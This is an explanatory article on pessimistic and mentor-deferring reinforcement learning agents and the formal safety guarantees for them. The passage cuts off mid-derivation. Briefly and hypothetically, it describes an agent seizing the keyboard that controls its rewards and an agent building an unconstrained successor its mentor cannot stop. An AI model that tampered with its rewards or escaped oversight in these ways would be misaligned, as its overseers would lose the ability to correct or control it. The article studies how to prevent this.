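# Pessimism and asking for help in deep reinforcement learning

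## What do pessimism and asking for help mean for a learning agent?

Pessimism and asking for help are two ways for a learning agent to act when it has too little experience to predict the results of its actions. A pessimistic agent chooses by a deliberately low estimate of each action's value, and the estimate is lower where the agent has less evidence. An agent that asks for help lets a mentor (a person or a trusted program) choose for it, which is also called deferral. Either way, the agent needs some measure of its own ignorance. In deep reinforcement learning, that measure has to come from a neural network, and this causes most of the difficulty.

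### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r (a single number) and arrives in a new state s′. In a medical example from Steier (2025), *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, the state is a patient's vital signs and the action is a choice of treatment. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the state.

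The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now. The value function V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s under a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows the policy. An agent that has the Q-function of the best possible policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q in each state.

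Nobody hands the agent that function, so it has to estimate it. Q-learning, a standard method, does so by repeating the Bellman update:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and in practice each update moves the old estimate only part of the way toward the target. This method uses one estimate to update another, which is called bootstrapping. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes Q, replacing a table with a separate entry for every state and action. The network produces a number for any input, including actions for which it had no data.

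### Why the maximum picks overestimated actions

Suppose three actions in state s′ all have a true value of 10, and the agent estimates them at 9.1, 9.6 and 11.3. The estimates average exactly 10, so their errors cancel out. But the update uses the maximum, 11.3, so with γ = 0.99 it passes an error of about 1.29 back to the previous state. Drawing new noise would not fix this, because the maximum would again favour whichever action had the most positive error. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, or maximization bias.

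The bias grows with the number of actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) calculated that if the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the expected excess is (m − 1)/(m + 1) for m equally good actions. That is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten. They also proved that unbiased errors from any source can push the maximum up, so a network that fits its data imperfectly can cause the bias even in an environment without noise.

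The same researchers looked for the effect in DQN, a deep Q-learning agent that had reached human-level scores on many Atari games. DQN's value estimates were sometimes far above the returns its policy earned, and in two games with extreme overestimates, scores dropped when the overestimation began. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to pick the next action and another to score it, so an overestimate in the first does not automatically carry over into the score. This reduces overestimation, but Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that some persists because the second network is only a delayed copy of the first. When they trained two Q-functions on separate samples of experience, overestimation fell further and scores improved on 47 of 57 games.

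Overestimation is harmful only when the errors differ between actions. If every action's value were too high by the same amount, the best action would still have the highest estimated value, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out.

### Learning from a fixed record

An agent that can try things out can correct its overestimates. If it overrates an action, it takes that action, gets a lower reward than predicted and lowers the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't do this during training, because it learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and does not interact with the world until training is over. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give health care as a case where this may be the only option, since no clinician would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but records of past treatment already exist.

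The main difficulty is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent later meets. Both the actions and the states can differ.

Actions can cause errors during training because the maximum in the Bellman update ranges over every available action, including those that nobody took in that state. Say the action with the estimate of 11.3 is a treatment that no physician in the records ever gave to such a patient. If that estimate is too high, no recorded outcome will pull it down, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how bootstrapping then spreads the error backward to other estimates. Worse, training steers the policy toward the actions with the highest estimates, so it tends to favor overestimated ones. Levine and colleagues reproduce an earlier experiment in which a standard algorithm learned a simulated running task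 offline, and its return rose and then fell sharply. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, which suggests something other than ordinary overfitting.

After deployment, a learned policy can run into trouble when it reaches states that are rare in the recorded data. This happens even to an agent that only imitates, from data that show the right action in every recorded state. Suppose it errs with probability ε on states like the recorded ones. Levine and colleagues cite a result that the best possible bound on its expected mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where more mistakes follow. If an expert also labels the states that the learner itself reaches, the bound grows only as Hε. With ε at 0.01 and H at 100, and leaving aside a constant, the first bound allows 100 mistakes in 100 steps, which guarantees nothing. The second allows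 one, which is a decent argument for keeping a mentor available.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Unfamiliar actions carry more uncertainty and larger estimation errors, and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces overestimation to this combination. An agent could use uncertainty as a warning of overestimation, but only if it measured the right kind.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the coin, but they could look the word up in a dictionary, while nothing can tell them in advance how the coin will land. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the environment, whereas uncertainty about the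 word is epistemic, which means it comes from lack of knowledge. More data would reduce only the epistemic kind. A treatment with ten thousand recorded uses and widely varying results has high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty. A treatment with no recorded uses has high epistemic uncertainty.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that if an agent must decide at once, it may be irrelevant whether its uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge or from chance. The distinction starts to matter when the agent can refuse, delay or gather information, and deferral is a way of refusing. Deferring can help a great deal when the mentor knows the untried treatment, but not when the outcome is as random as a fair coin toss. The distinction also matters for pessimism, because an agent that marks down every variable outcome is averse to risk in general, including risks it understands perfectly well.

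The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what the agent can observe. An outcome that looks random given only a patient's blood pressure may become predictable once a laboratory test result is added. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) observes that epistemic uncertainty in machine learning usually means uncertainty about a model's parameters after training. This narrow usage leaves out the possibility that the whole type of model is wrong.

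### How a deep ensemble measures disagreement

The most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty in a neural network is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks, five by default, on the same task. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the random order in which they see the data. They also tried an older technique, giving each network its own random resample of the data, but results got worse, perhaps because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

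Where data are plentiful, training pushes all five networks toward the same recorded outcomes, so their outputs end up close together. Far from the data, training doesn't force the outputs to agree, so they differ because the networks started with different weights. For example, the five networks might value a familiar action at 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, and an unfamiliar one at 4, 9, 10, 12 and 15. Both sets average 10, but their standard deviations, a common measure of ensemble disagreement, are 0.14 and 3.6.

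This is an expectation about how networks behave, and no theorem proves it. The evidence in the original paper is encouraging. Networks trained to recognise handwritten digits gave much less certain predictions on images of letters, and this effect grew with the size of the ensemble. But the networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1, so an unfamiliar input that resembles a familiar one can go undetected.

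In the full method for predicting a quantity, each network outputs a mean and a variance. The average of the variances captures randomness in the outcomes, and the spread of the means captures disagreement between the networks. In reinforcement learning, an ordinary Q-network outputs one number per action and learns by squared error, so an ensemble of them provides only the spread. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested using only the spread on a toy problem with 20 data points and found that it worked less well than also learning the variance.

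### Calibration, coverage, and order versus size

Predictions are well calibrated when their uncertainty estimates match the size or frequency of actual errors. For example, if a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, the forecasts are well calibrated. A network can be accurate without being calibrated, and vice versa.

A natural way to express uncertainty about a quantity such as a return is an interval, such as 8 to 12 with 90% confidence. The coverage of such intervals is how often they contain the true value. (Data coverage, by contrast, is how well the recorded data include the states and actions that a policy would visit.) Average coverage can hide poor coverage in unfamiliar situations. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 situations are familiar and 50 are not, and that the intervals contain the true value in 890 of the familiar situations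 and 10 of the unfamiliar ones. Overall coverage is 90%, but it is only 20% in the unfamiliar situations, where an agent most needs the warning. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the average version marginal coverage and the case-by-case version conditional coverage, which is a much stronger requirement.

An uncertainty estimate can also rank the errors correctly but get their size wrong. Suppose the agent's value estimates for three actions are off by 0.1, 1 and 5. One method gives uncertainties of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, which rank the actions correctly but are all ten times too small. Another method gives 5, 1 and 0.1, which have the correct average but rank the actions in reverse order.

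Which failure matters depends on how the agent uses its uncertainty estimates. An agent that may consult its mentor on the most uncertain tenth of cases needs only the ranking, so the first method would work well. An agent that must keep its errors under a stated limit also needs the right scale. Multiplying the first method's estimates by ten would correct them, but no multiplier would correct the second method's. Finding the right multiplier requires comparing estimated uncertainties with actual errors in cases with known outcomes. If the estimates are too small by a factor of two in familiar situations and twenty in unfamiliar ones, the ranking may still be right, but a multiplier that fits the recorded data will leave the agent badly overconfident elsewhere.

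Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ran a test relevant to both properties. They dropped every prediction below a chosen level of confidence and measured accuracy on the rest. If accuracy rises with the threshold, the ranking is informative. The scale is also right if predictions made with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. On a mixture of digits and letters, ensembles did far better than a method that needs less computation and randomly switches off parts of one network. That method made many confident mistakes. These networks were classifying images with fixed correct labels, whereas a value network learns from targets that it partly computes itself, so good results on images do not settle how well calibrated trained agents are.

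### Acting on a low estimate, or handing over

With a measure of uncertainty in hand, a pessimistic agent ranks actions by

average Q(s, a) − α × uncertainty(s, a)

where α sets the strength of the caution. If the subtracted margin is large enough to cover the likely error, the result is a lower confidence bound. With α at 1, the familiar action in the ensemble example scores about 9.9 and the unfamiliar one about 6.4, so the agent takes the familiar one. Agents that are free to explore often do the opposite and add the margin, because trying uncertain actions is how they learn. In offline reinforcement learning caution has won: *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the field's dominant design principle.

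A deferring agent asks a mentor for help when its uncertainty about an action exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 1, it would take the familiar action on its own but ask the mentor before taking the less familiar one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest the same approach for classifiers, with a person or a simpler model taking over when confidence is low.

A pessimistic agent misses unfamiliar actions that happen to be excellent, and when every option is unfamiliar, it still picks one. An agent that can ask for help can defer to a mentor in that last case, but this takes up the mentor's time and requires a competent mentor to be available. It therefore makes sense to combine pessimism with asking for help, and there are proofs that idealised agents that do so rarely cause unprecedented harm.

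A trained agent has something much rougher, perhaps five networks and a hand-picked α. In a related case, Steier warns that guarantees that assume values are linear in known features can create misleading confidence when applied to arbitrary features from a deep network. The assumptions behind the proofs for pessimistic and deferring agents may be just as easy to break. How far those proofs still hold when a neural network supplies the uncertainty depends on exactly what they assume, and on whether the network's uncertainty estimates are correctly ranked and sized in situations the data did not contain.

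## What do the formal pessimistic agents guarantee?

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proved that an agent that combines pessimism with asking a mentor for help does at least as well as the mentor in the long run, and asks less and less often. More unusually, they also proved that the agent probably never causes an event that has no precedent. Nobody can list every bad outcome in a complicated environment, so a designer can't simply forbid them all. The agent instead avoids new kinds of events in general, good or bad, and leaves it to the mentor to cause them first.

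The agent is a mathematical idealisation. Except in very simple worlds, nobody has the computing power to run it.

### How the agent chooses and when it asks

The agent reasons with world-models, which are complete hypotheses about the environment. Given everything that has happened so far and the next action, a world-model assigns a probability to each possible observation and reward. The agent considers a countable class of world-models, meaning that they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, perhaps without end. The class can be large enough to contain every environment that a computer program could simulate. The setup does not assume that situations repeat or that mistakes can be reversed. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Cohen and Hutter rescale values to the same range.

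Each model ν starts with a positive prior weight w(ν), and the weights sum to 1. After every step, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to what just happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the updated weights form the posterior.

The pessimism comes from a parameter β between 0 and 1. The agent ranks the models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β. It then scores every plan by the lowest value that any model in this set gives it, and follows the plan with the highest score. Suppose it is comparing two plans:

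| | Model A | Model B | Model C | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior weight | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Value of the bold plan | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | not needed |
| Value of the cautious plan | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | not needed |

With β at 0.8, the set needs only models A and B, and the agent chooses the bold plan because its worst case is 0.8, against 0.6 for the cautious plan. With β at 0.95, the set must also include model C. The bold plan's worst case then drops to 0.1, while the cautious plan's is 0.5, so the agent switches to the cautious plan. An agent that averaged over all its models would choose the bold plan whatever the last 3% predicted.

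Pessimism on its own would leave the agent stuck with what it already understands, so at any step it can hand the choice of action to a mentor. The agent keeps a second posterior over possible mentor policies, which it updates only on steps where the mentor acts. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random, according to their posterior weights, and computes the value X of letting that mentor act in that world. It compares X with Y, the worst-case value of its own best plan. It also draws a positive random number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2. It defers if

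X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

If X is 0.9 and Y is 0.5, the agent defers whenever Z falls below 0.4, which happens 20% of the time. If the gap between X and Y is only 0.04, it defers 2% of the time. How often the agent asks therefore depends on how much better the mentor might do, rather than on whether uncertainty passes a threshold.

The rule about Y = 0 covers cases where, for every plan, some model in the set predicts zero reward. For example, a model might match the truth until step one million and predict zero reward from then on. If that model is still in the set at step one million, the agent defers, receives a positive reward and can permanently discard the model. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some small positive number, which lets them show that the rule applies only finitely many times.

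### As good as the mentor, with fewer and fewer questions

In the limit, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy is at least the value of the mentor's. The probability that the agent asks the mentor for help goes to zero.

The argument for both is roughly that the mentor cannot keep looking clearly better than the agent. If the mentor did, the agent would keep asking with some minimum probability. It would therefore keep seeing the results of the mentor's actions, and every model that kept its weight would come to predict those results correctly. The worst-case value of acting like the mentor would end up close to its true value. But the agent picks the plan with the best worst case, so it would already be doing at least that well, and the gap would close. Once it closes, X rarely exceeds Y + Z.

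The agent can also outperform its mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor flips a fair coin at each step to choose heads or tails. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time, so it does more than imitate the mentor.

The results hold in the limit but come with no rate, so they could take a thousand steps to apply, or more steps than anyone will ever run. The theorem also compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current situation, including any lasting damage the agent has already done.

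### The agent rarely sets a precedent

An event E, in this theory, is any set of histories that end in an action, and E happens when the history so far belongs to the set. "The agent has just pressed the red button" is an event, and so is "everyone is probably about to die". Cohen and Hutter prove that with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

the agent never causes E for the first time, over its whole lifetime. Here μ is the true environment, w(μ) is its prior weight, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. Nobody has to tell the agent what E is.

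The proof depends on an imaginary world, μ_E, that behaves exactly like the true environment, μ, until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. Cohen and Hutter let the agent's class contain every world-model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory. A program for μ_E only has to run μ and check at each step whether E has happened, so μ_E is in the class too if that check takes little enough time and memory. The constant c_E is the prior weight of μ_E relative to that of μ, w(μ_E)/w(μ).

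Until E happens, μ and μ_E assign the same probability to everything the agent sees. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their ratio stays at c_E and the agent gathers no evidence that E is harmless, however long it runs.

While μ_E is in the set of top models, any plan that would immediately cause E has a worst-case value of zero. If another plan has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent defers to the mentor for that step under the zero rule. Either way, the agent does not cause E itself. μ_E is in the set whenever its posterior weight is above 1 − β, because the models outside the set have a combined weight below 1 − β.

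So the agent can fail only if the weight of μ_E drops to 1 − β or lower, which requires the true model's weight to drop with it. Unlucky observations can cause this, but a large drop is unlikely. The chance that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. Likewise, a gambler who plays only fair games and cannot go into debt has at most a 1/c chance of ever multiplying their money by c. For the agent to fail, the true model's weight must fall from w(μ) to (1 − β)/c_E or lower, and substituting this drop into the rule gives the bound.

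Suppose the true environment starts with 1% of the prior weight, so w(μ) = 0.01, and c_E = 0.001. Then μ_E starts with a weight of one in 100,000. The failure bound is at most 1% only if 1 − β is at most a hundredth of that weight, or one in ten million, so β has to be at least 0.9999999. Even a β of 0.99 would give a bound of 1,000, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

The same β protects against many events at once, because every failure in the proof has the same cause, a chance fall in the true model's weight. So in this example, there is a 99% chance that the agent avoids causing any new event with a c_E of 0.001 or more, including those nobody thought of.

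But c_E can be far smaller than 0.001. If the prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program, 0.001 corresponds to about ten extra bits, which is very few for describing a catastrophe. An event that took 100 extra bits to describe would have a c_E of around 10⁻³⁰, and keeping the same 1% failure bound would require 1 − β to be around 10⁻³⁴.

In the theorem, to "cause" E means to bring it about immediately, as michaelcohen (2020) points out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen's forum post about the paper. An action today that leads to E in ten years belongs to a different event, something like "taking an action that will probably lead to E". The theorem can cover that event too, but recognising it may take much more computation than recognising E, in which case the agent's models may not include it.

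### Would such a cautious agent ever act?

The main objection is that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe may always defer, which would make it useless. Rohin Shah raised this in a comment on the post while summarizing the work for the Alignment Newsletter. The worked example makes the objection plausible, because at a β of 0.9999999, any model with more than one ten-millionth of the weight can rule out an action. Early on, a great many models have that much weight, and for almost any action, at least one of them will predict disaster.

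The objection is wrong if taken literally, since the probability of asking goes to zero for every β below 1. But this is little reassurance without knowing how fast it falls. michaelcohen concedes that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting, and says he is unsure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust.

The paper's more practical reply is to let the mentor choose the first N actions and treat the posterior at that point as the new prior. If the true model then holds half the weight, w(μ) is 0.5 instead of 0.01, and the required 1 − β loosens from one in ten million to one in 200,000. However, watching the mentor avoid E leaves the other factor, c_E, unchanged, because the evidence does not distinguish μ_E from μ. Even if the true model held nearly all the weight, 1 − β could be no more than about one in 100,000. Part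 of the objection also still stands, since the mentor-led period is itself a period of deferral that the designers schedule in advance.

michaelcohen also suspects that a much lower β would do in practice. He imagines an agent with two theories about where its rewards come from: either they reflect how satisfied its operators are, or they depend on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. If the keyboard theory is right, seizing the keyboard pays very well. But a pessimistic agent that takes both theories seriously will notice that seizing it would leave the operators unsatisfied, so the plan has a poor worst case. If the keyboard theory had 60% of the weight and the other theory 35%, any β from 0.6 up would be enough. That is a reasonable argument about dangers that one of the leading theories already predicts. It gives up the theorem's main attraction, which was protection against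 dangers that nobody had in mind.

Something similar applies to an informal argument in the paper's appendix that the agent would outperform people. A 99% pessimistic agent should act on any pattern it is more than 99% sure of, and Cohen and Hutter tentatively think that people very often miss patterns that clear. They may be right, but at 99% pessimism the safety bound in the example gave no useful guarantee.

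### Putting a number on the deferrals

A successor to this agent, from Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), does have finite bounds. It maximises an ordinary average over models rather than the worst case. Its pessimism comes from the prior, which allows for rewards as low as −L, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that has always received good rewards therefore has much more to lose than to gain from trying anything new. With L at 1,000, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to lower a plan's value to about −1. When the value of the agent's best plan is −1 or lower, a mentor takes over. The agent also hands over to a mentor at random times to explore, and the probability of starting such a handover falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million.

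Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor on only about T^(2/3) of the first T steps. Their safety result is also stronger than the 2020 one. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), the agent never causes E before a mentor has. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a fixed constant. The guarantee holds with certainty, and the condition on L does not involve w(μ).

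They also bound how many times, on average, a low value forces the agent to defer:

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w(μ))

L and this bound both double with each additional bit of K(E). Ignoring C, L has to be about a million for an event that takes 20 bits to recognise. With γ at 0.99 and w(μ) at 0.01, the bound is then roughly 480 million steps of deferral. The real number could be far lower, but the proof does not rule out an agent that defers for a very long time.

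Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent has other limits. No computer can run it exactly. It avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, including any achievement that would take more skill than its mentors have. It might also build a successor without its constraints, and a mentor who then took over might be unable to stop that successor. Approximating the agent also creates problems. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) gives a counterexample in which agreement about when to defer does not ensure that the event is avoided.

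Several years earlier, Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had obtained finite bounds by assuming a much smaller world. Kosoy was concerned with traps, which are states that ruin all later rewards. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 every time and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, but in a second possible world the buttons are swapped. An agent that does not know which world it is in cannot be sure of doing well by itself, but an advisor who knows can reveal the right button with one press. Kosoy's agent takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers. Otherwise it delegates. The bound on the number of delegations grows as the fourth root of the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ), so a horizon 10,000 times as long multiplies the bound by ten. The agent also approaches the best possible performance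 even if the advisor falls short of it, as long as the advisor never enters a trap and has some minimum chance of taking the best action in each state.

### Asking when nothing similar has come up before

All of these agents update a Bayesian posterior, which is rarely feasible in a realistic environment. The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) doesn't use a posterior. It asks for help when its current input is far from the inputs it has asked about before.

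The agent gets an input at each of T steps and either acts or asks a mentor. Its payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe then, given that none has happened yet. Its objective is the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period. Small risks add up, so an agent that is 99.99% safe at each of 10,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The agent never observes its payoffs, since in reality people see whether an accident happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

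Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding a fatal mistake over T steps minus the agent's. Most learning theory asks only that the average regret per step go to zero. An algorithm that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps does well by that standard, but the standard is inadequate when a single mistake can be fatal. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to go to zero as T grows. This is possible because the agent can know T in advance and be more careful when T is larger.

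To learn anything about inputs it has not asked about, the agent needs some link between one input and another. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption local generalisation. Write p(x, a) for the chance that action a avoids catastrophe at input x, and m(x) for the mentor's action there. For any two inputs x and x′,

|p(x, m(x)) − p(x, m(x′))| ≤ λ × distance(x, x′)

where λ is a constant. If λ is 1 and two inputs are 0.01 apart, borrowing the mentor's action from one for use at the other changes the risk by at most one percentage point. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on two X-rays, which probably call for the same response. If the risk of cancer did jump at 3 mm, the assumption could still hold, but only under a representation that put those two X-rays far apart.

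Local generalisation is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm whose query rate goes to zero has regret that approaches 1, the largest possible value. In their proof, they divide the range of inputs into many small sections and choose the right action in each one independently, so an answer in one section doesn't help in any other. With more sections than queries, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess lowers the payoff only slightly, because the sections are narrow, but over enough steps the product of payoffs falls to nearly zero, while the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe.

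That construction needs a mentor whose policy can be as intricate as the sections require. The positive result rules this out by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions. The class must have finite VC dimension, which limits how many inputs it can label in every possible way, and the inputs must not be too concentrated in one place. If an adversary can choose the inputs freely, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement.

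The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. At each step, it usually draws a policy at random by weight, and that policy proposes an action. The algorithm then finds the nearest earlier input for which it asked because of unfamiliarity and the mentor gave the proposed action. If that input is farther away than a threshold, the algorithm asks the mentor. It also asks at random occasionally to keep the weights up to date.

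The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the threshold limits how much harm any one mistake can do. The agent uses a smaller threshold as T grows, chosen so that the product of these two limits and the share of steps spent asking both go to zero. If inputs have n dimensions, the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), leaving aside constants and logarithms. The regret and the share of steps with a query therefore fall extremely slowly when inputs have many dimensions. Over a million steps, one-dimensional inputs give a regret of 0.01 and a query on 10% of steps, while ten-dimensional inputs give a regret of about 0.5 and a query on 72% of steps.

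### When one mistake changes everything after it

In that problem, the regret compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs. If an early mistake led the agent into worse situations, the regret would not count the fact that the mentor would have avoided them. Plaut and colleagues remove this gap in their 2025 paper. Their agent acts in an environment with infinitely many states, some of which it can never leave, and it is never reset. Regret is now the total reward the mentor would collect on its own path, minus what the agent collects on its path. If the agent falls into a trap at the first step, where the mentor would have gone on to high reward, regret grows with every step the agent spends there, whereas Cohen and Hutter's comparison would add no regret after the fall.

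The proof reuses the catastrophe result. Whenever the agent acts differently from the mentor, it can change the probabilities of its next state. Plaut and colleagues treat these changes as the risk, and show that an agent that keeps their total small will mostly visit states like those the mentor would visit. Regret in the new setting is then at most about T times the regret in the catastrophe problem. The catastrophe regret shrinks as T grows, so this bound grows more slowly than T, and the average regret per step goes to zero. The number of mentor queries also grows more slowly than T.

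Both quantities grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms. With n = 100 dimensions and a million steps, the bound allows queries on 93% of steps. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as only barely sublinear when n is large, and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that starting the agent off with recorded data could improve the bounds a lot, because it would not have to ask questions across the whole state space. The agent also doesn't use rewards while it learns. It becomes nearly as good as its mentor by learning what the mentor does, but unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, it cannot notice that heads gives more reward than tails.

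### What each result assumes

These safety guarantees are all relative to a mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may well be reckless too. The other assumptions differ between guarantees, and whether a trained neural network could meet them is a separate question.

- Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is in the agent's countable class of models and has positive prior weight. The event E must be cheap enough to recognise that μ_E is in the class as well. For the results on performance and querying, the mentor's policy must be in the agent's class of mentor policies, and real rewards must stay above a small positive number. The agent must also be able to compute its posterior and plan with it.
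- Ebtekar and Cohen assume an environment within reach of computer programs, real rewards that are never negative, an event that a short program can recognise, and an L large enough for that event. Their prior is uncomputable.
- Kosoy assumes finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, with the truth among the hypotheses. The advisor never enters a trap and takes a best action with at least some minimum probability. The designer has to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular planning horizon.
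- Plaut and colleagues, in the work on catastrophe, assume local generalisation and a mentor policy from a known, learnable class. The agent does not need to know λ or how to represent its inputs, but it does need the exact distance from its current input to the nearest relevant one it has asked about.
- For irreversible environments, Plaut and colleagues keep those assumptions and add that the agent observes the full state. Local generalisation must now hold for the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. They compare the exact distances to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built.

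## What does pessimism guarantee when an agent learns only from recorded data?

An agent in offline reinforcement learning has no mentor to ask, only a fixed set of records. Pessimism still gives it a more modest guarantee than the formal agents have. With high probability, the agent earns nearly as much reward as the best policy if the records cover that policy well. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) proved a general version of this result. The result requires a penalty at least as large as the agent's estimation errors, so it is not enough for the penalty to be larger where the agent knows less.

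### A choice between two actions

The simplest case is a single decision. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the records contain 400 trials of action A with an average reward of 0.60 and 4 trials of action B with an average of 0.75. Four trials are weak evidence that B is better. An action whose reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability would average 0.75 or more in four trials 31% of the time.

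Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random numbers, gives a margin for this kind of error. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use it to set the penalty for each action a:

Γ(a) = √( ln(2k/ξ) / (2N(a)) )

Here k is the number of actions, N(a) is the number of recorded trials of action a, and ξ is the accepted chance that the margin is too small for at least one action. With ξ = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.074 for A and 0.74 for B.

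| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 400 | 4 |
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Penalty | 0.074 | 0.74 |
| Average minus penalty | 0.526 | 0.010 |
| A tenth of the penalty | 0.0074 | 0.074 |
| Average minus a tenth of the penalty | 0.593 | 0.676 |

A pessimistic agent with the full penalties chooses A. If the agent divides both penalties by ten, B's penalty is still larger by the same ratio, but the agent chooses B. The choice changes once the penalties are too small by a factor of about 4.4. So this agent needs the size of the two uncertainties on the same scale as the rewards, as well as their correct ranking.

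### Why subtracting the penalty works

Picking the action with the highest average recorded reward can go badly even when most of the records come from the best action. In an example from Rashidinejad and colleagues, the best action always pays 0.5 and makes up most of the records, while each of the other actions pays 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If ten of the others appear once each, there is a 94% chance that at least one has an average of 1, in which case the agent picks an action with that average. They also prove that for any number of records from 500 up, there is a problem in which the best action makes up about nine tenths of the records and an agent that picks the highest average still loses almost 0.3 in expected reward.

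This is the optimizer's curse again, and it is worse when some actions have few trials, because their averages vary more. Jin and colleagues call it spurious correlation, since the agent uses the same data to estimate the actions' values and to choose among them.

Subtracting a large enough penalty removes this source of loss. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) contains a compact version of the argument. Write V for an action's true value and L for its lower confidence bound. The agent's loss, V(best) − V(chosen), is equal to

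[V(best) − L(best)] + [L(best) − L(chosen)] + [L(chosen) − V(chosen)]

The last bracket is never positive, because L is a lower bound on V. The middle bracket is never positive either, because the agent chose the action with the highest L. That leaves V(best) − L(best), which involves only the best action. This gap is at most twice the best action's penalty, because that action's average may be too low by Γ and the agent then subtracts another Γ.

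If A is really the better action in the example, the agent therefore loses at most 0.148, however misleading the four trials of B were. An agent that chose the action with the higher average could lose up to the sum of both penalties, about 0.81. The difference arises because the environment determines which action is best, regardless of which action happened to do well in the data, so the best action is not selected for having a favourable error.

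If B is the better action, twice its penalty is 1.48, which guarantees nothing because rewards only go up to 1. The agent may then earn much less than B would have given it. It can still be 95% confident that A, the action it took, is worth at least 0.526.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues extend this to tasks with H steps, without discounting. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backward. For every state s and action a at step h, it computes

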